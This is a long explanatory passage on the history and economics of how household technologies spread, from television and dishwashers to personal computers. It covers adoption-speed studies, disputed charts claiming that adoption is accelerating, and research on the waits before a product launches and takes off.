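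Colour television had a smaller advantage over what people already owned. The Federal Communications Commission approved the lasting American colour standard in December 1953, and sets went on sale the next year for about $1,000, several times the price of a black-and-white set. Owners of older sets could watch the same broadcasts in black and white, so they lost little by waiting. For years the networks showed few programmes in colour, partly because few viewers could see them. Colour sets did not reach half of American homes until the early 1970s, nearly twenty years after their launch. Black-and-white television had reached half of homes about seven years after the post-war market began.

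Much of that time passed before colour television began to sell well. *Macroscopic and microscopic perspectives for adoption of technologies in the USA* still places it in the faster of two groups of technologies, which spread about three times as fast on average as the slower group. Once sets were cheaper and most evening programmes were in colour, households replaced their old sets fairly quickly.

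### Entertainment and housework

The DVD player was among the fastest of these products to spread, and the dishwasher was among the slowest. The table converts the yearly speeds in Woo and Magee's data into the number of years each product took to spread through American households. The last column is their estimate of how fast the main technology behind each product improved.

| Product | Years from launch to 10% | Years from 10% to 50% | Yearly improvement |
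|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 50 | 35 | 3% |
| Washing machine | 26 | 35 | 3% |
| Refrigerator | 13 | 11 | 3% |
| Personal computer | 11 | 14 | 36% |
| VCR | 19 | 5 | 25% |
| CD player | 6 | 6 | 27% |
| DVD player | 3 | 4 | 27% |

A DVD player needs a power socket and a television, which nearly every home had by 1997. A built-in dishwasher needs a water supply, a drain and a gap in the kitchen units, and a tenant may need the landlord's permission. The DVD player also worked much like the VCR, and its price fell quickly. According to Coplan, the price had fallen to 58% of the launch price when sales took off, only two years after the launch.

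The companies behind the DVD had also agreed on a single format, so buyers didn't have to guess which format would survive, as they had with VHS and Betamax cassettes. *Convergent Hollywood, DVD, and the transformation of the home entertainment industries* attributes much of the DVD's success to unprecedented cooperation between the film, electronics and computing industries. However, the marketing scholar Christophe Van den Bulte found that products with early rival standards, and those needing heavy investment in infrastructure, spread faster as a group than other household durables, so rival standards don't necessarily slow a product down.

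In *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, the economic historians Sue Bowden and Avner Offer look at how appliances affect people's time for a more general reason why entertainment appliances spread faster than housework appliances in the United States and Britain. A television fills spare hours with something people enjoy. Bowden and Offer found that housework appliances such as washing machines, which should free up hours, didn't shorten the domestic working day until television began to take up large parts of it. They think people watched more television until another hour of it was no more satisfying than an hour of housework.

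Bowden and Offer also argue that families bought entertainment appliances first because entertainment became steadily cheaper and met a strong need for stimulation. The whole family could enjoy it, while housework appliances were "gendered", meaning that they mainly concerned the women who did the work. In terms of the threshold model, one possible reading is that if the woman who would gain from a washing machine has little say over the family's money, the household may value it at less than it is worth to her.

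*Appliances and their impact* also supports the point about time. It used a 1997 Australian survey that recorded both the appliances in each home and the time people there spent on housework. Most earlier arguments had to infer appliance ownership from the date. The survey showed that appliances rarely reduced women's unpaid work and sometimes went with more of it. The survey can't fully settle which caused which, because homes with more washing and cooking to do have more reason to buy machines.

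An appliance could be well worth having even if it didn't shorten the housewife's working day. The number of household servants in America, relative to population, fell by about two fifths between 1900 and 1920, according to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, and better-off housewives began doing with a vacuum cleaner what a maid had done with a broom. Their working day grew longer even though the machine saved labour, but a family that had lost its maid had a good reason to buy one.

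Housework appliances also spread at very different speeds, so the use of time can't explain everything. The refrigerator went from 10% to 50% of households in eleven years, faster than the personal computer and in less than a third of the time the washing machine took.

Bowden and Offer remarked that entertainment benefited from rapid technical innovation, and the improvement rates in the table are consistent with this. Across eighteen products, Woo and Magee found that those with faster-improving technology spread faster, especially at first. Products that improved by an extra ten percentage points a year climbed to 10% penetration about 36% faster, or 24% faster after adjusting for price and the type of buyer. From 30% to 50%, the relationship was not statistically significant. Household products that cost more than about $1,000 in 2015 money also took more than twice as long to reach 10%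 as cheaper ones with similar rates of improvement.

Some economists suggest that a technology improves fastest while many new firms are competing for early buyers. Woo and Magee tested this by comparing how fast technologies improved up to 10% penetration and up to 50%, and found no consistent slowdown. Sales growth therefore seems to fade because most willing buyers already have the product, even as it keeps improving.

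The improvement rates are limited evidence about why some technologies spread faster. The five appliances with electric motors, including all three in the table, share a single rate, which measures improvement in how much power a motor gives for its weight. A shared rate can't explain why the refrigerator spread faster than the dishwasher, and motor power has little to do with why most people buy a dishwasher. The faster-improving technologies are also mostly the newer ones, so anything else that sped up adoption over the century would look like an effect of improvement.

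### The freeze on new television stations

A household can know about a product, want it and be able to afford it, but still have no reason to buy it because something the product depends on is missing. American television had this problem between 1948 and 1952. Existing stations were interfering with one another, so on 30 September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission stopped processing applications for new ones while it revised its plan for assigning channels. It expected this to take some months, but the freeze lasted until April 1952.

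Companies that already had permission could still build television stations, and a little over 100 were on the air by the end of the freeze on new permits, but they were very unevenly spread. New York and Los Angeles had seven each. Denver and Portland, Oregon, had none until later in 1952, so before then most people there would have had no use for a television set, whatever its price.

The freeze's effect on the national figures is less obvious, because most of television's fastest growth happened while it was in force. The share of households with a television rose by about 14 percentage points in 1950, from 9% to 23.5%, as households within reach of a station bought sets. It then rose by about 11 points in each of the next three years. On a logistic curve, the yearly gain should have kept growing until the share reached half, in 1953. The lack of a signal in many places would explain why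 the gains shrank early, and the opening of new stations would explain why they then held up. But the Korean War brought credit controls and shortages of materials in the same period, so the freeze was probably not the only cause.

The freeze may also have left some areas behind for years. In 1955, television was still much less common in the South than in the Northeast, but Southern households were also poorer and more rural, which would have slowed adoption even with plenty of stations. The cities without a station are clearer evidence, because we know households there were waiting for a signal.

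Fitting a contagion or threshold model to the national adoption curve would wrongly blame slow learning or unwillingness to pay for some of the delay that supply problems caused. The same is true of hybrid corn, which became available late in some states.

### What 1,750 adoption curves have in common

Comparing two products can suggest why one spread faster, but it is easy to pick a pair that suits an argument. Greene and colleagues looked for patterns in a much larger collection, the Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) dataset. They wanted to know how fast climate technologies might spread, but most of the technologies they used have little to do with the climate. Their 5,990 national series cover 228 countries and 130 technologies, including televisions, vaccines, canals and salt production. The 1,750 series that fitted a logistic curve well enough cover 112 technologies.

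In the same study, technologies spread faster, with steeper curves, if each unit was smaller and cheaper, if they needed less material for each dollar of value, and if they wore out or needed replacing sooner. The table groups the technologies by other features and gives the 10–90 time calculated from each group's median steepness.

| Feature | Faster group | Slower group |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simple: 23 years | Complex: 37 years |
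| Customisation | Standardised: 23 years | Customised: 40 years |
| Replaces an existing technology | No: 20 years | Yes: 34 years |
| Needs a feedstock, such as fuel | No: 26 years | Yes: 37 years |

Greene and colleagues found that technologies that did something new spread faster than replacements. They had expected the opposite, since people already know what a replacement is for. The DVD player doesn't fit this result, but colour television does, because people whose old set still worked had a reason to wait.

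Technologies adopted mainly by individuals spread faster than those adopted by firms, apparently mainly because individuals tend to buy small, cheap products. When Greene and colleagues held unit size and cost constant, individuals adopted technologies more slowly than firms did. One possible reason is that firms can more easily calculate whether a purchase will pay for itself, although the study doesn't test this.

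Smaller technologies tended to spread faster, but among those adopted mainly by firms, size, material use and lifetime had no clear relationship with speed. Across the whole dataset, the most expensive technologies spread slightly faster than those just below them in cost.

Newer technologies also spread faster. For each decade later that a technology first went on sale, the predicted steepness, k, rose by 0.02. Near the middle of the dataset, that would shorten a 10–90 time of 27.5 years to about 24. Greene and colleagues estimated that the 10–90 time fell from 44 years for technologies first sold in 1743 to 7.2 years for those first sold in 2011. The trend remained when they held size, material use or lifetime constant, one at a time, so smaller size alone doesn't explain it. *Technological progress at national level* also found rising speeds in 27 technology datasets, especially for information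 and communication technologies. It found that adoption often takes longer in countries that start early than in countries that start later and can learn from them.

Some of the trend could come from the choice of technologies. People recorded little about minor products in the eighteenth century, so the older technologies in the dataset tend to be major ones such as canals and railways, which would have spread slowly in any period. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. They also point out that technologies usually need to have succeeded to have an adoption record, so the results can't show which features help a new product survive.

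These patterns leave most of the variation in speed unexplained. The year of first sale accounts for 27% of it across individual series, and for 18% when each technology counts only once. Unit size accounts for about 7%. Differences between countries explain less, and a measure of how capable a country's government is accounts for only 2%. No combination of features that Greene and colleagues tried explained more than 32%.

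That is well below Rogers's 49–87%, but the two figures measure different things. Rogers described how people perceive an innovation, while Greene and colleagues used features that researchers can record, such as weight and price, for 130 technologies. They had no measure of how much better each technology was than the alternative, or how easily people could try it. Still, someone who knows a new product's size, complexity and launch date can make only a rough guess at how fast it will spread.

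The dataset measures some technologies by market share and others by yearly production or installed capacity, so a curve for tonnes of salt may not mean the same as a curve for homes with a television. Forty-two technologies have figures for only one country, while some others have figures for dozens, so widely recorded technologies count many times over. The main results for launch date, size, material use and lifetime still hold when each technology counts once. The accepted manuscript, which *Nature Communications* released in 2026 before final editing, reports 1,750 series out of 5,990 in its main text but 1,555 out of 5,599 in its methods section.

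A more important limit for explaining speed is that Greene and colleagues gave each technology one fixed value for each feature, and each national series a single steepness for its whole climb. They could show that technologies that started out cheap tended to spread faster. They could not test what happened when a technology became cheaper as it spread, which is what drives adoption in the threshold model.

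## Are technologies adopted faster than they used to be?

American households adopted new products faster around 1980 than just after the Second World War, perhaps twice as fast. Statistical studies that compare many products at once show this, but most people know the idea from a couple of popular charts, which are much weaker evidence. The studies also give reasons to doubt that the trend will simply continue.

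### Two charts and their copies

The better-known chart plots the share of American households that owned various products over the twentieth century. The telephone's curve rises over decades, while the curves for more recent products such as the VCR are much steeper. An early version appeared in *Time Well Spent* (1997), an essay by W. Michael Cox and Richard Alm for the annual report of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

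Cox and Alm wanted to show that ordinary families could afford more and more things, so they converted prices into hours of factory work. A colour television cost 562 hours' pay in 1954, 174 in 1971 and 23 in 1997. Their chart of fifteen products illustrated how much families had come to own, rather than how quickly they adopted each product. Cox and Alm list their sources together, including trade associations, almanacs and government departments, without saying which figures came from where, so the curves are hard to reproduce.

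Reaction Wheel traced the chart's later history. Cox and Alm published a new version in *The New York Times* in February 2008, with a credit to the designer Nick Felton. *Harvard Business Review* redrew it in 2013 for an article called "The Pace of Technology Adoption is Speeding Up", and credited Felton rather than Cox and Alm. By then the chart no longer listed its sources and was being used to make a new argument.

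According to Woo and Magee's figures, the mobile phone went on sale in 1983 and reached half of American households about eighteen years later. The *Harvard Business Review* article said this took five years or less, starting around 1990, compared with decades for the telephone. It counted the telephone's slow early years but left out the mobile phone's. Even counting from 1990, the mobile phone took about eleven years.

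The other popular chart shows how long each technology took to go from invention to use by a quarter of Americans. The data come from the website of *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who argues that technological change will keep accelerating. *The Economist* made a chart from them in March 2014. DeSilver (2014), in *Chart of the Week*, reproduced it for the Pew Research Center to mark 25 years since the first proposal for the web. The news site Vox published its own version the same year, but after criticism it replaced Kurzweil's data with figures from the Federal Communications Commission. All three charts originally used the same data, so they were not independent evidence that adoption had sped up.

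### Unlike dates and unlike products

Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* criticized Vox's chart for using inconsistent starting dates. The chart counts television from 1926, when John Logie Baird first demonstrated it in public, but the mobile phone from 1983 and the internet from 1991, when ordinary people could start using them. If the chart also counted the internet and the mobile phone from their first demonstrations, the internet would start in 1969, when researchers sent the first message between two computers on the Arpanet, and the mobile phone in the mid-1970s.

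The table applies each rule to all three technologies. Television reached a quarter of American households early in 1951. The mobile phone probably reached a quarter in about 1997, and the internet probably in about 1998.

| Technology | Years to a quarter, from first demonstration | Years to a quarter, from public availability |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 25 (from 1926) | 5 (from 1946) |
| Internet | about 29 (from 1969) | about 7 (from 1991) |
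| Mobile phone | about 22 (from 1975) | about 14 (from 1983) |

The internet appears to have spread much faster than television only if we count television from its demonstration and the internet from its public release. When we use the same rule for both, television spread slightly faster. The choice of 1946 as television's starting date matters, because counting from its public launch in 1939 gives 12 years, including the wartime halt in production. But adoption doesn't speed up steadily from one technology to the next under any of these choices.

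Gizmodo suggests measuring how long a technology takes to go from about 5% to 50% of households, which it admits is just as arbitrary but which avoids arguments about invention. By that measure, television took roughly five years. The mechanical refrigerator went from 8% of households in 1930 to 44% by the end of the decade, despite the Depression.

The charts also compare products that needed very different amounts of groundwork, as the landline and the mobile phone did. *Dangerous S-Curves Ahead!*, a blog post about the Vox chart by a teacher of the history of computing, makes a similar point about recorded music. People took to the iPod quickly, but the Walkman had already accustomed them to carrying music around, and the phonograph had accustomed their grandparents to recorded music. If we treat all three as stages in the spread of recorded music, the iPod's rapid adoption came at the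 end of a process that took a century.

The same post shows that the shape of an adoption curve can depend on when the chart starts. Electric cars were popular in America in the early twentieth century, and ownership peaked in about 1920. Petrol cars then displaced them until interest revived decades later. Ownership since 1900 therefore doesn't follow an S-curve, but a chart that starts with the revival looks like the beginning of one.

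Both charts also leave out products that failed or have not yet succeeded. This affects recent products more than old ones, because slow products from a century ago have had time to succeed. The dishwasher took about 50 years from its launch to reach 10% of American households. A product launched in 1980 and spreading at the same pace would not reach 10% until about 2030, so nobody has had a reason to chart it yet. Without these slow recent products, the newest curves would look steep even if the speed of adoption had never changed.

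*Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, by the technology policy think tank ITIF, lists possible examples of recent technologies that spread slowly. Home robots went on sale in 2002, Fitbits in 2007, consumer 3D printers in 2010 and virtual-reality headsets in 2015, and by 2019 none of them was close to being in half of American homes. The headsets are not yet a fair example because they had been on sale for only about four years. But home robots had been on sale for seventeen years, more than twice as long as television took to reach half of homes after the Second World War.

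Some successful newer products spread more slowly than older ones. By Reaction Wheel's figures, the personal computer took 24 years to go from 10% to 75% of households, while radio took 12. ITIF gives similar figures for radio, which rose from 10% of households in 1925 to 68% a decade later.

### Thirty-one household products

Computers spread slowly, so not every new product spreads faster than the last, but the average speed could still have risen. Testing this requires measuring many products in the same way. In 1992 a marketing researcher did this for a large set of home appliances, fitting a diffusion model to each one and calculating several measures of speed. None of these measures had any statistical relationship with the year the appliance came out.

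Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, reached a different conclusion. He thought earlier studies had several weaknesses in their methods, and he used American data from 1923 to 1996 on a wider set of products, 31 electrical household durables including radios, televisions, VCRs, mobile phones and personal computers.

He estimated each product's ceiling at the same time as its steepness, k, and fitted all the products in a single model. Ceilings are especially hard to estimate for recent products, which may still be spreading when the data end. For example, the personal computer rose from 10% of households in about 1986 to 30% in about 1996. From those two readings, the logistic formula gives a 10–90 time of about 33 years if the ceiling is 100%, but 16 years if it is 35%. Setting the ceilings of recent products too low therefore makes adoption appear to have sped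 up when it hasn't. Estimating everything together makes this error less likely but can't rule it out, since some of the products were still spreading in 1996.

Van den Bulte found that k, the speed of adoption, averaged about 0.48 and rose by about 0.09 a decade. At the average speed, a product takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The estimated time fell from 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980, which means speed grew by about 2% a year.

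The 10–90 time is 4.39 divided by k, so if k rises by the same amount each decade, the 10–90 time falls by less each decade. On Van den Bulte's trend, it fell by about three years in the decade after 1946 and by about a year and a half in the decade after 1966. Even if k keeps rising at the same rate, later generations will notice less and less difference.

The trend fits some products well, but it is an average and can tell us very little about how fast the next product will spread. Television passed 5% in about 1949, for which the trend gives a 10–90 time of about 13 years, and it took a little under 11. The DVD player passed 5% in about 1999, after Van den Bulte's data end. Extending his trend gives about 5.4 years, which is within the 5 to 7.5 years that the ownership figures imply. The personal computer passed 5% in the early 1980s, for which the trend gives between six and seven years,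 but it took 24 years just to go from 10% to 75%.

The study of home appliances may have found no trend partly because of the products it covered. Appliances such as washing machines spread slowly in every period, and the average speed of adoption in the wider set of products rose partly because different kinds of product arrived.

### Richer buyers and different products

Van den Bulte then looked for the causes of the acceleration. Growing purchasing power and changes in unemployment, demographics and the kinds of product on sale accounted for almost all the differences in speed among his 31 products. Once he allowed for them, he found no remaining trend over time.

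Adoption did speed up, although people sometimes read this result as showing that it never did. A family in 1980 saw faster changes in what its neighbours owned than a family in 1946. Van den Bulte's model accounts for the change without assuming that shifts in tastes and values made people keener on new things, as some researchers had suggested.

The threshold model shows that rising incomes alone can speed up adoption, even if households become no more eager to buy. In the earlier example, incomes stayed the same while the gadget's price fell by $50 a year, and ownership took about 5.1 years to go from 10% to 90%. If every household's income also rises by $125 a year, about 3% of the average, more households become able to afford the gadget each year, and the 10–90 time drops to about 4.1 years with the price falling at the same rate.

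Rising incomes also help explain why the telephone spread more slowly than later products. ITIF points out that most Americans could not afford a telephone when it first went on sale. By the late twentieth century, even many poor households had some money to spare for new products, so a price cut made a product affordable to a much larger share of the population.

If these are the causes, adoption will keep getting faster only as long as they keep changing in the same direction. Purchasing power can stagnate, and unemployment rises in every recession. The mix of products can also slow the average, for example if the next important ones are expensive and need building work. Reaction Wheel makes the same argument about communication. News of a product once took months or years to reach everyone, and faster communication probably sped up adoption, but news now travels almost instantly and can't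 get much faster.

Purchasing power rose through most of the period from 1923 to 1996, but so did advertising, consumer credit and many other things that might speed up adoption. With only 31 products, it is hard to separate the effect of income from these other effects. Van den Bulte's model also covered changes in the speed of adoption as each product spread. If a product spreads more slowly in years of high unemployment, the long-run trend can't be the reason, so the evidence on the business cycle is stronger than the evidence on the gradual growth of purchasing power.

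### Why products that need infrastructure looked fast

Van den Bulte found that radio, black-and-white television, colour television and the mobile phone spread faster than the other products. This seems surprising, because all four needed large investments in transmitters and other infrastructure before they were any use.

This is probably because he measured speed only after a product had reached 5% of households. Television took about 22 years to get from Farnsworth's first electronic transmission in 1927 to 5% of American homes. Much of that time went on developing the equipment, agreeing on technical standards and opening stations, and the Second World War interrupted the work. The study's measure of television's speed excludes all of those years but includes the rise from 9% to 87% of households in the 1950s.

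Needing new infrastructure can delay a product for decades, but it can also make the product spread faster once the infrastructure arrives. When a city got its first television station, every household within range had a reason to buy a set at the same time, including many that could have afforded one for years. In a town that already has electricity and running water, purchases of washing machines are more spread out, because families buy one when they can afford it or when they get tired of doing without.

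Selection may exaggerate the effect. Companies build transmitters only when they expect plenty of customers, and a product that doesn't attract them may never reach 5% and so never enter the data. The group also contains only four products, all for communication or entertainment, so it is hard to tell whether they spread fast because of the infrastructure or because people like to talk and be entertained.

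Van den Bulte found that products with competing standards early on also spread faster after reaching 5% adoption, but the group included only the VCR and the personal computer. The VCR spread quickly, while the personal computer did not, at least as a share of all households. One possible explanation is that the model adjusted for price, and the computer may have spread quickly for such an expensive product. Another is that in 1996, before the internet had given most households a reason to buy a computer, the share that would eventually own one looked low, so adoption seemed closer to complete than it was. In either case, it would be a mistake to conclude that competing standards help a product spread.

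### Shorter waits and similar climbs

Because Van den Bulte's measure starts at 5%, it can't show whether the wait before that has changed. Three marketing researchers looked at this wait in a 2010 study of successive generations of the same kind of product, such as the VCR and the DVD player in home video, or black-and-white and colour sets in television. The study covered 39 generations in twelve markets, including video game consoles, disk drives and industrial markets such as steelmaking.

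The researchers dated takeoff by sales growth, and required much faster growth when hardly anyone had the product. Sales had to grow by 600% in a year at a penetration of 0.1%, but by only 25% at a penetration of 3.5%. On average, the first generation of a product took 7.3 years from launch to takeoff, the second 5.6 and the third 2.9.

Later generations of a product, such as the iPod after the Walkman, seem to take off faster because they launch at later dates, when buyers are richer and news travels faster, rather than because earlier generations prepared the market for them. When the researchers put both launch date and generation into one model, launch date had a clear effect on the time to takeoff, but generation no longer had a statistically significant one. The average time to takeoff fell from 17 years for products launched before 1940 to 3.7 years for those launched between 1940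 and 1980, and 1.6 years for those launched later.

Earlier generations may still make a difference. The study covered so few generations in each market that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers describe several ways a second generation might benefit from the first. The makers of the DVD player had years of experience with the VCR, and the DVD player's average price halved from $500 to $250 in its first two years. The VCR's price rose at first, from about $600 in 1972 to $714 in 1976, before falling to $564 in 1977, when sales took off.

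The researchers found no significant acceleration after takeoff from one generation to the next in any market except steelmaking. Newer generations took off sooner but then spread at much the same rate as older ones. For example, by Woo and Magee's figures, the DVD player took 16 fewer years than the VCR to reach 10% of American households, but only about one year fewer to go from 10% to 50%.

Van den Bulte did find faster climbs, and the difference between the two results comes partly from what was compared. Van den Bulte compared products as different as washing machines and mobile phones, and found that part of the acceleration came from the change in the kinds of product. The study of generations compared each product with its own predecessor, so the kind of product stayed roughly the same. Many of the generations also came out only a few years apart, which left less time for purchasing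 power to rise between them.

### Does adoption slow down again with each wave?

Reaction Wheel proposes that adoption speeds up and slows down in waves. At the start of a wave, such as electrification, new products spread slowly because people have to build power stations, settle technical standards and learn what the technology is for. Later products spread quickly because all of this is already in place. Then a new wave begins with unfamiliar products, and adoption slows again. On this view, the popular charts show the fast end of one or two waves, and people forget how slowly each started.

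The theory would explain why the VCR and the personal computer spread so differently in the same years. The VCR was a late product of the electrical wave and plugged into a television, which nearly every family had. The personal computer was an early product of the information technology wave. Under the theory, trivial products can also spread quickly if they come late enough in a wave. Manufacturers introduced the electric carving knife in 1964, and about a third of American households had one by 1971. The electric blender took roughly three times as long to reach a third of households, but far more homes today have a blender than an electric carving knife.

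If the theory is right, the technologies that begin each wave should spread at a similar slow pace, however many years separate them. One way to test this is to compare electricity with information technology, as Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) do in *General Purpose Technologies*. Both spread to most industries, kept improving and made many further inventions possible. To give them comparable starting points, the paper dates each from the year when it accounted for 1% of the power or capital used in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology.

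Jovanovic and Rousseau found that households were adopting the personal computer about as fast as they had adopted electricity. Their figures stop in 2003, but other surveys extend the comparison to 2006.

| Years since start | Homes with electricity | Homes with a personal computer |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8% (1907) | 8% (1984) |
| 25–26 | 35% (1920) | about 30% (1996) |
| 35 | 68% (1929) | 73% (2006) |

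Electricity and the computer spread through homes at nearly the same pace, and this doesn't depend much on the choice of starting dates. Electricity took 22 years to go from 8% to 68% of homes, and the computer took 22 years to go from 8% to 73%. The 68% figure, for 1929, looked like the weakest in the electrification record, but Jovanovic and Rousseau also put it at nearly 70%, using the government's historical statistics.

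Firms adopted information technology more slowly than they had adopted electricity. The growth of electricity's share of factory power stopped accelerating by about 1905, 11 years after electricity's start date. The growth of information technology's share of business equipment and buildings kept accelerating until about 1997, 26 years after information technology's start date. Electricity also reached nearly all manufacturing industries at about the same time, while some industries barely used computers until after 1985.

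This is puzzling if falling prices drive adoption, because computers got cheaper far faster than electricity did. Relative to other prices, the price of electricity fell by a factor of about 10 over the twentieth century, while the price of computing power fell by a factor of about 10,000 in four decades. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that people may have waited to buy because prices were falling so fast. If a $2,000 computer will cost $1,400 next year, a family that waits a year saves $600. They also think that the main barrier for households was learning to use a computer, and a lower price doesn't remove that barrier.

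Electricity had different obstacles. Wiring a house was expensive, and power lines took a long time to reach the countryside. Most families also had little to plug in besides lights until after 1915, when affordable appliances began to appear. The two technologies spread at the same pace for largely different reasons, so the match could be partly a coincidence. This is only one pair, but it is hard to reconcile with a general law that newer technologies spread faster, since the computer had 77 years of rising incomes and better communication in its favour.

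The other half of the theory, that products spread faster as a wave gets older, has less support. Radio was an early electrical product, yet it spread very quickly in the 1920s and 1930s, while many homes still had no electricity. The dishwasher spread slowly throughout the century. Some products are also hard to assign to a wave. The VCR went on sale after information technology's start date, and the DVD player was both a digital device and an accessory for the television. If we can assign a product to a wave after seeing how fast it spread, almost any result will fit the theory. A proper test would assign products to waves before measuring how fast they spread.

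Waves could still account for some of the acceleration that Van den Bulte found. His products were all electrical, and he compared 1946 with 1980, a period that covers the later part of the electrical wave, when adoption should get faster according to the theory. His finding that the mix of products explains part of the trend is compatible with this. If waves did contribute, it would be a mistake to extend his trend into a period dominated by computers, as the slow spread of the personal computer suggests.

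A longer record is needed to see whether adoption gets faster from one wave to the next. Greene and colleagues estimated that 10–90 times have fallen since 1743, a period that covers several waves, which suggests that adoption has sped up over the long run. But the early part of their record over-represents large technologies, because nobody at the time recorded how quickly households took up small ones such as kettles.

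## How long do inventions wait before they spread, and how many never do?

Penetration charts usually begin when a few per cent of households already own a product, so they hardly show two earlier waits. The first, called incubation, is the time between a working invention and its launch on the market. The second is the time between launch and takeoff, when most products sell slowly for some years. Researchers have measured both waits, but almost only for products that eventually succeeded.

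### From invention to launch

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, measured incubation time for 32 household products in the United States. They aimed to count from the last patent filed before launch, when development was more or less complete, to the first year with records of substantial sales. The average was 8.3 years and the median was 7. The electric knife went on sale in the year of its invention, while the dishwasher took 23 years.

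These dates are rough because Kohli and colleagues took most of the invention dates from encyclopedias and chronologies, which may record an early demonstration instead of a final patent. For example, they date television's invention to 1927, when Farnsworth could transmit only a single line, so its 12 years of incubation include much of the work of making it usable.

Of the electronic products in the study, those that depended on programmes, recordings, software or a network tended to wait longest before spreading. Radio, television, the VCR, the CD player, the personal computer and the mobile phone took 12 to 17 years, while calculators, digital watches and the others took 3 to 9. But a lack of these complements can't be the only cause of a long wait, because the room air conditioner took 22 years and needed little besides a power supply.

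Kohli and colleagues used the Bass model to see whether incubation affects later sales. In this model, the chance that someone who hasn't yet bought the product buys it now is p + qF, where F is the share of eventual buyers who already have it. The coefficient p covers people who buy without being influenced by earlier buyers, and q measures that influence. Sales peak ln(q/p) / (p + q) years after launch. With the study's average values, 0.0076 for p and 0.276 for q, the peak comes after about 13 years. If p is only 0.001 and q stays the same, early sales are much slower and the peak comes after about 20 years.

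Products with longer incubation had a lower p (correlation −0.41) and took longer to reach peak sales (correlation 0.68). The dishwasher, whose sales took 49 years to peak, accounts for some of the second correlation, which falls to a still fairly strong 0.54 without it.

The same obstacles that delay a product's launch probably also put buyers off afterwards. A long incubation therefore probably doesn't slow sales by itself, and launching a product earlier wouldn't necessarily make it spread sooner. The length of incubation can still improve forecasts. When Kohli and colleagues added it to forecasts that already used early sales, the type of product and the launch year, the average error fell from 33% to 26%.

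### From launch to takeoff

Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, found that sales of new consumer durables typically jump, by more than 400% on average in the year of takeoff, rather than following the smooth curve that marketing textbooks usually draw. They dated the jump using a growth threshold that falls as sales get larger, like the one in the later study of product generations.

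In the study, products launched before the Second World War took an average of 18 years to take off, while the 16 launched after it took an average of six. At takeoff, the post-war products cost 63% of their launch price and had reached only 1.7% of households. A chart that starts at 10% of households therefore omits both the wait before takeoff and the takeoff itself.

A second study, *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007), lists the period of slow sales before takeoff for 30 innovations first sold between 1849 and 1984, including industrial ones such as turbojet engines. From its figures, the average wait from first sale to takeoff is about 14 years and the median is 10. Innovations first sold before 1946 took 19 years on average, and later ones took nine. For the everyday consumer products in the later group, from the home freezer to the mobile phone, the average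 is just under six years. That agrees with Golder and Tellis, although the two studies have some products in common.

The table combines the invention dates from Kohli and colleagues with the sale and takeoff dates from Bayus and colleagues. The two studies date some launches differently, so the incubation times here don't exactly match those above.

| Product | Invented | First sold | Took off | Years from invention to sale | Years from sale to takeoff |
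|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 1889 | 1915 | 1945 | 26 | 30 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 1907 | 1911 | 1934 | 4 | 23 |
| Radio | 1910 | 1919 | 1923 | 9 | 4 |
| Clothes dryer | 1930 | 1935 | 1950 | 5 | 15 |
| VCR | 1958 | 1974 | 1980 | 16 | 6 |
| Personal computer | 1962 | 1974 | 1982 | 12 | 8 |
| CD player | 1969 | 1983 | 1985 | 14 | 2 |
| Mobile phone | 1970 | 1983 | 1986 | 13 | 3 |

Only the wait after launch seems to have become shorter. Kohli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between a product's launch year and its incubation time before launch. The CD player took off two years after it reached the shops, but that was 16 years after its invention.

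Studies that measure from invention to widespread use find much longer times. The UK Energy Research Centre reviewed 14 innovations in 2015 and found an average of 39 years from invention to widespread commercialisation, according to The Mindworks' *It takes long from invention to commercialization*. That average includes both waits and at least part of the rise in adoption that follows.

### What sets off a takeoff?

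Golder and Tellis found that price was strongly related to takeoff. Many of the products they studied took off when the price was near $1,000, $500 or $100, which suggests that buyers were waiting for a round number. Agarwal and Bayus argue in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002) that the arrival of competing firms matters more. The first versions of a new product are usually primitive, and new firms improve the product, advertise it and find shops to sell it. In all 30 of their markets, the number of firms rose before sales took off.

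"Price itself is unimportant in causing sales in the market to take off," Agarwal says in MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*. Sales of turbojet engines, for example, took off while their price was rising. But airlines and air forces buy engines for different reasons than families buy freezers, so the example is weak evidence about household products.

The personal computer is a better example. Bayus and colleagues report that its price fell by 20% a year between 1974 and 1982. At that rate, it would have fallen to about 64% of the launch price by 1976, close to the average level at which the products in Golder and Tellis's study took off. Sales did not take off until 1982, when they nearly quadrupled to more than 3 million. By then the price was about a sixth of the launch price, and as many as 93 firms had been competing in the market.

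Bayus and colleagues also found that new firms push prices down, but fast-falling prices make a market less attractive to other firms. They conclude that cutting prices too quickly could delay takeoff. This conclusion is tentative because they studied only 30 markets, and price and competition affect each other. Firms may also enter because they can see that demand is about to grow, in which case their arrival would predict takeoff without causing it.

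From a household's point of view, the two explanations are more alike than they seem. In the threshold model, a better product at the same price can attract as many buyers as a price cut, and new firms often offer both better products and lower prices.

### Television before 1946

Television took off after the Second World War, about twenty years after Farnsworth's first transmission. The picture he showed reporters in 1928 was an inch and a half square. In December 1930 he told *The New York Times* that households would soon be able to buy moderately priced sets.

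One obstacle to television was a dispute over who owned the invention. The Census Bureau recounts that David Sarnoff, the president of RCA, offered Farnsworth $100,000 for his laboratory and patents in 1931. Farnsworth refused, and RCA challenged the patents. The Patent Office ruled in Farnsworth's favour in 1935, and RCA later paid for a licence. It is hard to say how much the dispute delayed television, because RCA's own engineers were working on it throughout.

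Manufacturers also disagreed about how many lines a television picture should have. A set can show a broadcast only if it uses the same number of lines as the station. RCA favoured 441 lines, while its rival Philco wanted more. The Federal Communications Commission held back full commercial broadcasting until the industry agreed, because early buyers might otherwise have ended up with useless sets. The industry settled on 525 lines in 1941, months before the United States entered the war.

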